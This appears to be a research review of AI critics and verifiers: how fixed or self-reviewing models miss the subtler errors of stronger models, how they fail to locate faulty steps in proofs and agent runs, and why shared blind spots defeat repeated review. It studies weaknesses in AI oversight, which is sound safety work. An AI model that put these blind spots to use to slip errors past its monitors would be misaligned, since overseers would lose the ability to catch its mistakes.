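Faulty keys probably exaggerate the drop from 68% to 17% but don't account for all of it. If they did, and Qwen2.5-72B were equally good at catching both policies' real errors and never rejected a correct answer, three quarters of the Qwen3-32B answers marked wrong would have to be right, since 68% of the remaining quarter is 17%. That seems too many for a model of this size on problems that include competition mathematics. The team also used several programs and two language models to recheck answers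 that the first program had marked wrong, which should have caught most correct answers in an unusual format. And GPT-4o's answer about the primes really was wrong.

A figure of three quarters is no longer implausible for the models of late 2026. Anyone repeating the test with these models would need experts to check the answers marked wrong before counting missed errors.

### Mistakes that policy and verifier share

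The comparison between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B has another weakness. Unlike Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B comes from the same developer as the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B. The verifier may have accepted Qwen3-32B's errors partly because it tends to make similar ones itself.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models and found that verifiers tended to accept incorrect answers from themselves and from their own model family. The more a model's solutions resembled the verifier's, the more of its wrong answers the verifier accepted. *Verification Mirage* (2026) isolated the effect of authorship by having six models judge the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a model would accept a wrong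 answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own.

Models' errors also tend to become more similar as the models grow stronger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to agree when both are wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure, and differences in question difficulty did not explain it. A strong critic may therefore miss a strong model's mistake because it would have made the same one.

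But shared mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because nearly all the verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested, including weak ones, missed more of the strong policies' errors. If shared mistakes were the only cause, weak verifiers should be most lenient towards weak policies, whose errors are more like their own. The example with the primes also involved models from two different developers.

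Shared mistakes matter most when a model reviews its own work, as in many matched-strength comparisons. Lu and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. By contrast, Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that self-critique improved with scale, but they asked people to rate critiques, while Lu and colleagues counted verdicts.

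Newer training methods may have contributed to the change. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They suspect that models which already check their work while solving a problem gain little from checking it again. The mistakes left in the final answer are ones the model has already missed once.

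Using a reviewer from another model family helps, but only partly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors, but they still made some of the same mistakes.

### A replication within one model family

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) repeated the fixed-critic comparison with models from a single family. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini judged answers to GSM8K problems from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It caught 88% of the smallest model's wrong answers and 45% of the 14-billion-parameter model's. Most of this fall in error recall came below 7 billion parameters, and the differences among the three largest models were within the margin of error.

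All the policies came from one developer and the verifier from another, so a difference in family can't explain the drop. However, the team did not match the problems across policies, and it used GSM8K's original answer key, in which some answers are wrong. As policies make fewer real mistakes, errors in the key account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. The largest model had only 67 answers marked wrong, and some of them may have been correct.

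Together, the two studies are fairly strong evidence that better policies' errors are harder for a fixed verifier to catch. Zhou and colleagues controlled for the choice of problems, and Rajput and colleagues controlled for policy family. The effect's size is much less certain, because neither team had experts recheck the answers marked wrong.

### How much a stronger verifier helps

If a fixed verifier falls behind, developers can replace it with a better one. Zhou and colleagues tested how much this helps by comparing each model's skill at solving problems with its balanced accuracy as a verifier. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers a verifier accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

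On problems that the models solved 40–50% of the time, better solvers were steadily better verifiers. On harder problems, being a better solver largely stopped helping. For example, on mathematics problems with an average success rate of 20–30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of around 70% when verifying. Being able to solve a problem also did not guarantee that a model would notice a mistake in another solution. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly all of the easiest problems, yet their balanced accuracy on them differed by about 10 points.

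The team also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers that filter out wrong answers. GPT-4o had little advantage on the easiest and hardest problems, or when a strong policy had written the answers. With strong policies, neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about 10 points, partly because there were fewer errors to remove, but the verifiers also caught a smaller share of those errors. On language-reasoning questions answered by the strongest policy, both verifiers caught fewer than half of the errors, and the small one caught more than GPT-4o.

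A weaker model can be the more economical choice when its errors are easier to detect. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was only 2.5 points, because the smaller model's errors were easier to detect.

GPT-4o is no longer a strong verifier, and newer models can do much better. Rajput and colleagues had three verifiers judge a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to difficult competition problems. GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini accepted only 5–9%. The improvement came with false alarms, since GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. Those figures imply that it rejected roughly 15% of the correct answers. The model being judged was also small, so the result is little evidence of how well a strong verifier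 can judge a strong model.

A verifier's overall score can also hide how often it misses errors. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models trailed frontier models by at most about 10% in balanced accuracy but were considerably more likely to accept a flawed proof.

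## Is locating an error harder than noticing one?

The verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested only had to accept or reject an answer. A critic also has to say where the error is. If it objects to the wrong passage, the person checking the critique spends time on sound work, and training based on the critique can penalize a correct step. Researchers test critics of step-by-step solutions on three tasks:

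- **Whole answer:** decide whether the solution contains any error.
- **Every step:** mark each step as correct or faulty.
- **First error:** name the earliest faulty step, or report that there is none.

A critic can pass the first task and fail the third. In an invented example, someone tries to prove that x³ = 4x has exactly two real solutions.

| Step | Proof | Right label | Critic's label |
|---|---|---|---|
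| 1 | Suppose x is a real number and x³ = 4x. | correct | correct |
| 2 | Dividing both sides by x gives x² = 4. | faulty | correct |
| 3 | So x is 2 or −2. | faulty | correct |
| 4 | Both values work: 2³ = 8 = 4 × 2, and (−2)³ = −8 = 4 × (−2). | correct | correct |
| 5 | The equation therefore has exactly two real solutions. | faulty | faulty |

The mistake is in step 2, which divides by x even though x might be 0, and 0 is a third solution. Steps 3 and 5 depend on that mistake. The critic noticed that 0 solves the equation and objected to the conclusion. It was right to reject the proof, but it caught only one of the three faulty steps and named step 5 as the first error. A reader could easily trace the problem back to the division in a five-line proof, but in a fifty-step proof, tracing it could be most of the work of checking.

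Scores for noticing an error and locating it aren't directly comparable, because a guess is much less likely to be right about the step than about the verdict. A critic that flips a coin rejects half of all faulty solutions. If it then picks one of nine steps at random in each solution it rejects, it locates the first error in about 6% of all faulty solutions.

### From ProcessBench to Hard2Verify

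*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and experts marked the first faulty step in each. The experts stopped there because later steps are hard to label. If a solution arrives at x = 2 when x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still not lead to the correct answer.

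People found the task difficult too. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators, out of up to five, agreed on them. For the remaining faulty solutions in the hardest set, the first three annotators all agreed only 48% of the time. In that set, 52% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a faulty step. A study that relies on an answer key, as Zhou's did, counts such solutions as correct.

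By 2025, the models that wrote those solutions were far weaker than the best available. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify to test critics on stronger work. They took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. After filtering, 200 solutions remained. Fifty-two annotators graded them, taking 90 minutes on average for a first pass through one solution.

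The graders counted a step as faulty if it lacked sufficient justification or built on an earlier error, even if its own logic was valid. By this strict standard, 780 of the 1,860 steps were faulty, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct.

The team then tested 29 critics and process reward models (models trained to score each step of a solution). Five of the critics show the pattern:

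| Critic | Faulty solutions rejected | Faulty steps caught | First error named | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 63% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 79% | 53% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 44% | 26% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 14% | 12% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 10% | 1% | 98% |

GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of about 90% when judging whole answers and 71% when locating the first error. Part of that difference came from the prompt. When the team had GPT-5 label every step and took the first one it marked as faulty, its score for locating the first error rose to 77%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved even more, from 52% to 66%.

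This second method gives the cleaner comparison because the verdict and the location come from the same review. The published rates imply that GPT-5 rejected 148 of 158 faulty solutions, and that its first objection was to the right step in 107 of those 148. So in roughly a quarter of the faulty solutions it rejected, GPT-5 noticed that something was wrong but first objected to the wrong step.

Weak critics instead failed by approving nearly everything. GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the faulty ones. Many of the mistakes were gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 left out a case in a proof by cases. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted both steps.

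### Why one model's score halved

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, the best result at the time, but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. The score is the balanced F1, the harmonic mean of how often the model identifies the first error in a faulty solution and how often it approves a correct one. It is low if either rate is low.

It would be tempting to read this as a fixed critic falling behind stronger policies, but much more than the policies changed:

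- The problems were harder and newer. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, point out that ProcessBench's problems had been public for years, so a model may have seen their solutions during training.
- About 79% of Hard2Verify's solutions answer open-ended questions, such as proofs, compared with 10% in ProcessBench. Process reward models typically learn whether a step can still lead to the right final answer, and a proof has no short final answer to reach.
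- Hard2Verify's annotators rejected steps for insufficient justification, a stricter standard than many critics had learned to apply.

The sample was also small. The published percentages for this model are consistent with a test on 100 solutions, only 18 of them correct. The 41-point drop shows that a high score on ProcessBench did not carry over to frontier proofs, but nobody can say how much of the drop came from subtler errors. Researchers still use ProcessBench, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM again had the best overall score on it in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

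Comparing the three authors within Hard2Verify removes most of these differences. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed solutions from all three models to largely the same problems. All three critics caught errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest author, which fits what Zhou and colleagues found. But Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 was the stronger author, with more fully correct solutions. GPT-5 also caught Gemini's errors less often than its own, so a blind spot shared by author and critic can't fully explain this.

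The strict grading may exaggerate Claude's position. If a solution goes wrong early, many later steps count as faulty, and a critic that finds the original mistake can flag them all. This raises recall measured over steps for those solutions, even though their mistakes are no easier to notice.

### More thinking and more attempts

Critics did better when they reasoned for longer. On the every-step task, raising the reasoning setting from low to high lifted the balanced F1 of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 61 to 75, and GPT-5's from about 76 to 86. Pandit and colleagues also tried combining up to 16 low-effort reviews by the smaller gpt-oss-20b, taking the majority label for each step, but this was hardly better than a single low-effort review.

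They suggested that checking a proof is sequential work, so many rushed judgements can't replace a careful one. Wang and colleagues' results point to another explanation, that majority voting discards correct findings. They ran gpt-oss-120b three times on each Hard2Verify solution. Each run caught 52–55% of the faulty steps, but the runs often caught different ones. Recall was 52% when they kept only the steps that at least two runs flagged, and 74% when they kept every step that any run flagged, while precision fell only from about 85% to 81%.

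Barkallah and colleagues applied the same rule to eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini and found about 90% of the faulty steps, but lost more precision. Repeated reviews can therefore help a great deal when a single objection is enough to count. Wang and colleagues gained a little more by having the three copies debate their findings. The panel scored 82.3 at about a sixth of the cost of one review by Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 73.7.

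### Is checking a step easier than writing it?

Pandit and colleagues also had the three models check their own solutions. For each problem, they compared the solve rate, the share of steps that annotators marked as correct, with the verification rate, the share of steps on which the model's verdict matched the annotators'. The verification rate was usually higher, which the team took as a hopeful sign that verifiers might not need to be as powerful as the models they review.

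The comparison supports much less than that. A critic that approves every step agrees with the annotators on exactly the correct steps, so its verification rate equals the solve rate without any checking at all. The difference between the rates is

verification rate − solve rate = (faulty steps caught − sound steps flagged) / all steps.

A critic's accuracy exceeds the solve rate whenever it flags more faulty steps than sound ones, even if it misses most of the errors. Across the whole benchmark, 58% of the steps were correct, and GPT-4.1's verdicts would match about 63% of the labels while missing 86% of the errors. Beating the solve rate therefore doesn't show that a model finds errors more easily than it avoids them.

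*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured writing and checking separately, using university-level proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote valid proofs for 59% of the undergraduate problems and gpt-oss-120b for only 21%, yet both rejected about 38% of the invalid proofs they were given to check. GPT-5.5 had the highest writing score, 65%, and rejected 73% of the invalid proofs. Models that were better at writing proofs were generally better at rejecting invalid ones, but Opus wrote nearly as well as GPT-5.5 and still accepted most of the invalid proofs. The team had selected proofs on which another verifier gave inconsistent verdicts, so all of these models would probably catch more errors in an ordinary sample.

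### Right verdict, wrong reason

Kong and colleagues also checked whether a critic's location and explanation of the error matched the experts'. Under this standard, GPT-5.5's success on invalid proofs fell from 73% to 55%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had a wrong or incomplete reason. On average, the 11 models lost 12 points. Saunders and colleagues measured a different shortfall by comparing a model's scores with its critiques, whereas Kong and colleagues took the verdict and the explanation from the same review.

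The experts in this study recorded the first *fatal* error in each proof and listed repairable mistakes separately. Model-written proofs often contain a harmless slip, such as a wrong symbol, before the flaw that invalidates the proof. A test that accepts only the earliest error would penalize a critic for skipping the slip and naming the flaw. On benchmarks that don't separate fatal errors from repairable ones, some apparent failures to locate an error may be reasonable judgements about which error matters.

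An accurate explanation of an error is useful even when the error's location is already given. Wang and colleagues had Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super retry 877 competition solutions in which a panel of critics had flagged at least one step. The model got 71.2% of the retries right when given only the locations of the flagged steps, and 76.2% when also given the critics' explanations and severity ratings. With the additional information, it also turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones, 18 instead of 27.

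Newer critics show little sign of rapid improvement on the original test. When Wang and colleagues repeated the every-step task with GPT-5.4, it scored 85.3, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5. Because some labels are disputed, there may be less room for improvement than there seems to be. With a different prompt, which told critics to drop vague objections, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. Opus was right in 82% of its objections but caught only 62.5% of the faulty steps.

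AI critics have more room to improve in research mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected an error, and gave the original versions to GPT-5.4 mini. Even with eight runs per paper, the model missed about 40% of the known errors. They also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, using errors that expert referees had described. One ordinary review found 54% of these errors. When the model first rewrote the proof as self-contained pieces and checked each piece separately, it found 66%, with about the same precision. The set contained only 24 errors, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

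Unfamiliar material may be part of the difficulty. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an ordinary review of each whole proof caught 8 of 10 invalid proofs. The two it missed contained false mathematics that was unfamiliar to the model and looked rigorous.

### Finding the mistake in a long agent run

An AI agent works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands or opening web pages, and reading the results. A record of its work can contain a hundred or more steps, and one wrong action affects every later step.

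Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 records of failed tasks from systems in which several agents work together. They defined the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would have turned failure into success, assuming the rest of the run then went correctly. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the records and were unsure about 15–30% of their first judgements.

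GPT-4o was told that each run had failed and asked to name the agent and the step responsible. The best method for naming the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, but the best method for naming the step was right in only 14.2%. Guessing a step at random would have been right in about 12%. On the longest records, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step was close to zero.

Newer models do much better on short runs. *DeFA* (2026) describes a method that traces how a run's steps depend on one another. With the open model GLM-5.2, the method found the exact step in 52.7% of the same benchmark's runs, but in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps.

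Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, tested six models as critics of runs by single agents. The critics did not know whether anything had gone wrong. On software engineering tasks, the best model named the exact step of the first mistake in 26.8% of faulty runs. On command-line tasks, the best result was 32.3%.

The team concluded that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. Its detection scores reach 88% on the command-line tasks, but they combine precision with recall in a way that rewards flagging everything. Three quarters of those runs contained a mistake, so a critic that flagged every run would have scored 86%. GPT-5.5 flagged 98% of the faulty runs, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 80% of the clean ones. On software engineering, it flagged 82% of the faulty runs and roughly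 55% of the clean ones. In these experiments, the models had trouble noticing errors as well as locating them.

Counting only exact matches makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 22% of the faulty software runs but came within three steps in 49%, which might be close enough for a person reading the record to find the mistake. *AgentAtlas* (2026) suggests one reason for near misses: some models pick the result that reveals an error, while the answer key lists the action that caused it. The critic made a larger version of this mistake in the proof about x³ = 4x.

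Errors are harder to locate in longer runs, but a guess is also less likely to be right when there are more steps to choose from. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) helps separate the two effects because it also measures how well models label individual steps. On the longest quarter of its runs, accuracy fell by 11–22 points for naming the first error and by 4–13 points for labeling individual steps. The second drop can't come from having more steps to guess among. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no clear effect of length among short records, but locating the error exactly was particularly difficult in very long ones. Length affects whether critics can keep up with stronger agents, because each generation of agents can take on longer tasks.

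Some runs have no single mistake to find. In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up through several weak decisions. In other runs the first mistake was harmless, because the agent recovered and finished the task. Zhang's definition, which *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) adopts, leaves out harmless mistakes. But applying it requires judging how a run would have gone if one action had been different.

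Critics can learn to locate mistakes better. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs with a label for every step. It located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger general-purpose models, including on scientific tasks, which it had not seen in training. When Scout chose among several attempts at the same command-line task, the success rate was 90%, compared with 84% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. But choosing an attempt requires only an overall score for each run, so that gain does not depend on finding the right step.

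## What happens to reviews as errors become rarer?

A critic's precision falls as the policy makes fewer errors, even if the critic is as good as before. A short formula gives the size of the drop.

Let e be the share of outputs that are faulty, r the critic's error recall and f its false alarm rate. Out of N outputs, the critic correctly flags N × e × r and wrongly flags N × (1 − e) × f. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

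precision = (e × r) / (e × r + (1 − e) × f).

The number of faults that escape is N × e × (1 − r), which doesn't depend on false alarms at all.

In the following invented example, a critic reviews 1,000 code changes and always flags 5% of the sound ones by mistake.

| | Faulty changes | Error recall | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy | 200 | 70% | 140 | 40 | 78% | 60 |
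| Strong policy, errors equally easy to spot | 20 | 70% | 14 | 49 | 22% | 6 |
| Strong policy, subtler errors | 20 | 30% | 6 | 49 | 11% | 14 |

When the strong policy's errors are subtler, the critic misses most of them, and nearly nine in ten of its flags are wrong. Yet only 14 faults get through review, down from 60, because the strong policy would leave only 20 even without a critic. A fall in the number of bugs that reach users therefore doesn't show that review still works.

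The comparison assumes that the amount of code stays the same, which is unlikely if a stronger policy also makes code easier to write. With 10,000 changes instead of 1,000, 140 subtle faults would escape, more than twice as many as under the weak policy. People would also have 550 flags to check, 490 of them false.

To see how much a critic would have to improve to stay equally precise, divide the correct flags by the false alarms:

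correct flags / false alarms = e / (1 − e) × r / f.

When the share of faulty changes falls from 20% to 2%, e / (1 − e) falls about twelvefold, from 1/4 to 1/49. The ratio of recall to the false alarm rate has to rise twelvefold to compensate. Recall can't exceed 100%, so most of the improvement has to come from reducing false alarms. At 70% recall, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to 0.4%. A team could reach that rate by telling the critic to report only high-confidence findings, but that would usually also lower recall.

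### CriticGPT and the answers rated flawless

To train CriticGPT in 2024, OpenAI had contractors add bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. One function was supposed to create n separate lists. A contractor changed a correct line to `[[]] * n`, which creates n references to a single list, so editing one changes them all. The contractor then described the bug as a code reviewer would. To keep the bugs subtle, OpenAI asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

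The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code. McAleese and colleagues found that people often disagreed about which critique was better, but agreed much more when they knew of a specific bug that a good critique should mention. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on these rankings through RLHF.

CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. The team thought the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

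To measure the effect of the training, the team compared critics of several sizes with ordinary ChatGPT models of the same sizes. Larger models of both kinds missed fewer inserted bugs. Extending the trend for the ordinary models, the team estimated that one would need about 30 times more pretraining compute to match CriticGPT. This suggests that training a model as a critic can greatly improve error recall without making the model larger. But the estimate applies to inserted bugs, which also made up most of CriticGPT's training data. On errors ChatGPT had made itself, the same version of CriticGPT, which was more cautious and had received less training compute overall, could be less thorough than ChatGPT.

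The team made the critiques more thorough by adding a search. A program repeatedly forced CriticGPT to quote a passage and comment on it, which produced 28 candidate critiques of each answer. It then chose the one with the highest total of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages quoted.

McAleese and colleagues could adjust the bonus so that the critic missed fewer problems and invented more, or the reverse, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data. The best balance should depend on how common errors are. A bonus that works well when one in five answers is faulty could produce mostly false alarms when only one in 50 is.

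CriticGPT also did well on natural errors when it used the search. Contractors preferred its critiques to human critiques 63% of the time, and to ChatGPT's critiques just as often.

People also edited CriticGPT's critiques, often deleting comments and less often adding their own. The edited critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than critiques by people working alone. The editors were mainly filtering out false alarms. That helps when errors are rare and most flags are wrong, but it takes more work for each real error and does little about errors the critic misses.

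In another test, CriticGPT reviewed a large set of ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating.

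The critiques clearly exposed errors that the original raters had missed, but CriticGPT didn't necessarily find four times as many as a second person would. The 24% is a share of only the answers that CriticGPT objected to. If it objected to a quarter of all answers, its critiques would have led to downgrades for 6% of the whole set, the same as a second contractor working alone. Some downgrades may also have been wrong, since OpenAI noted that invented problems sometimes led its trainers to make labelling mistakes.

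About three quarters of CriticGPT's objections did not lead to a substantial downgrade. We would expect this because errors were rarer after a person had removed the answers with obvious ones.

Critiques from an early version of CriticGPT did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to difficult competition programming tasks. The contractors saw two solutions to a task, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a working solution, while the critic wrote only one critique of each solution. The team suspected that this difference in computing effort explained why the critiques didn't help.

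### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code, but in a large program a change can look fine by itself and still break something in another file. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues described a reviewer that OpenAI had trained as part of Codex, its coding system. It can search a whole repository and run code. When the team showed GPT-5 only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review helped further. Instructions to report more or fewer findings only traded missed problems against false alarms.

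The team's cost-benefit rule shows why precision matters so much. It weighs the work a correct finding saves against the work spent on checking and false alarms. Suppose a correct finding saves five hours, checking any finding takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another half-hour. With the weak policy from the earlier example, where 78% of flags are right, each flag saves about 3.3 hours on average. At 22% precision, each flag saves about 0.2 hours, and at 11% it loses about 0.4 hours. Under these assumptions, a reviewer is worth reading only if at least 18% of its flags are right. If the remaining bugs are more damaging, a correct finding saves more and the threshold is lower.

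Codex's reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes.

These percentages are closer to precision than to recall, and the small difference between them has several possible explanations. If we roughly count every comment that led to a change as correct and every other comment as a false alarm, the ratio of correct comments to false alarms is 1.13 on human code and 0.85 on Codex's, about a quarter lower. Codex may simply make fewer errors. If 20% of human changes were faulty and 16% of Codex's were, a reviewer with identical recall and false alarm rates on both would produce this gap. But if both made errors equally often, the same gap could mean that the reviewer catches 70% of people's errors and only 53% of Codex's.

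An experiment that varied the reviewer's thinking time gives more direct evidence about recall. The team collected problems that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then measured how many GPT-5.1-Codex found with different amounts of computation. The model found a large share of the serious problems with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But it consistently found a larger share of the problems in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and the difference grew as the team reduced its thinking time. Codex's errors may be subtler, or the reviewer may be repeating its own mistakes, since the same underlying model wrote and reviewed the code.

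The evidence supports a more limited claim than Trębacz and colleagues' conclusion that oversight is "not being meaningfully weakened". A reviewer whose comments lead to changes nearly half the time is still useful on Codex's code, but its recall could have fallen a good deal without lowering this figure. The thinking-time experiment suggests that some recall has been lost, at least when the reviewer has little time to think.

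The team also saw fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes. This is a better sign, because it concerns errors that got past review. However, a policy that makes fewer errors would have the same effect. In the example, escaped faults fell from 60 to 14 even though recall fell from 70% to 30%.

### What independent studies measure

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside OpenAI, found a difference in the opposite direction. It covered 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. When an AI agent started the conversation, a related code change followed in 24.5% of cases on human-written code and 30.9% on agent-written code. Only 928 of these conversations concerned agent-written code, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own work, so the result is no firmer than OpenAI's.

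How often developers act on AI comments also depends heavily on what counts as acting on one. Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 16.6% of the specific code edits that AI agents suggested, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted a comment as useful if a person marked it as resolved or said they had dealt with it. By that looser standard, about 71% of comments from Copilot, Cursor and Codex were useful.

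A review comment that developers ignore isn't necessarily wrong. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, only 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved comments received any reply. When developers explained why they hadn't resolved a comment, they most often said the suggestion was incorrect or the code was deliberately written that way. For comments without an explanation, nobody knows whether the reviewer raised a false alarm or found a real bug that the developer left in place.

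Even a reliable measure of usefulness would reveal little about missed errors. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on 174 past changes to Python projects, each containing a bug that developers later found and fixed. They judged 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A reviewer can make sensible suggestions about style and unusual inputs while missing the known bug.

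The best systems in that study found about a third of the bugs, far below the 71.9% that Yang and colleagues reported for Claude Opus 5. The two studies used different bugs and models. Pereira and colleagues also gave some of their reviewers only the changed lines, whereas Opus 5 could explore the whole repository.

Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' open-source set before the code was merged into the main codebase. The other half got past review and surfaced later. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs caught in review and 64.2% of those that escaped. All ten models in the study did worse on the escaped bugs, by 15 to 23 percentage points. Bugs that people overlook therefore tend to be harder for models as well, and the ones that nobody has found yet could be harder still.

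The team calculated that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, but did not observe them working together. In the test, people get credit for all the bugs caught before merging and none of the others, so the combined score is the average of 100% for the first group and 64.2% for the second.

Agents also did worse, by up to 25.5%, on code from two large private repositories at one company than on the open-source projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The models could not have seen the private code in training, but they may have seen some of the open-source projects, including the fixes. If so, the open-source results overstate how well the reviewers would do on new code.

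### Errors that nobody has found

All of these recall measurements start from a list of errors people have already found. Suppose a codebase contains 100 bugs and people know about 60 of them. A critic finds 48 of the known bugs and 8 of the unknown ones. Its measured recall is 80%, but its true recall is 56%, and more testing on the known bugs would not reveal the difference. The gap is likely to widen as policies improve, because subtler errors are less likely to be on the list.

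In OpenAI's thinking-time experiment, an earlier AI reviewer supplied the list of errors, so the test left out any that both generations of reviewer tend to miss. If the reviewers share blind spots with Codex, the test probably omitted more of Codex's errors than of people's, and so understated the difference in recall.

An incomplete list can also make a critic's precision look worse than it is, because a real bug that isn't on the list counts as a false alarm. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 code changes with those of human reviewers. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human comments, but about 40% of the additional problems it reported were meaningful.

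Software engineers have long tried to estimate the number of undiscovered defects from the overlap between inspectors. If two inspectors find mostly the same defects, few should remain, and if they find mostly different ones, there are probably many more. When one inspector finds n₁ defects, another finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, a simple estimate of the total is

n₁ × n₂ / m.

This works only if the inspectors miss defects independently of each other, and AI reviewers don't. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had each introduced a security flaw into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. GPT-6 Sol found 202 of the flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol found 148, with 144 in common. From these counts, the formula estimates 208 flaws in total. The two models had found 206 between them,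 so an engineer relying on the estimate would conclude that about two were left, when there were actually 59.

These two models come from the same developer, but 23 flaws escaped all eight models. Individually, the models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. If they had missed flaws independently, there would have been only about a 5% chance that even one flaw escaped all eight.

A case from Yang, He and colleagues' study of ordinary bugs shows how this can happen. In a change to the browser-testing tool Selenium, a code comment and the description of the change both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model accepted it. Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all trust the same misleading description.

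A more aggressive search can find some of the flaws that every model misses. When Yang, Yang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 in a system that Anthropic designed for security review, it found six flaws that all eight models had missed. But each of those six reports contained more than a dozen findings, so a developer would have had much more to check. By contrast, OpenAI's security plugin made GPT-5.6 Sol report fewer findings and lowered its recall by 8.3 points, mostly because the model more often reported nothing.

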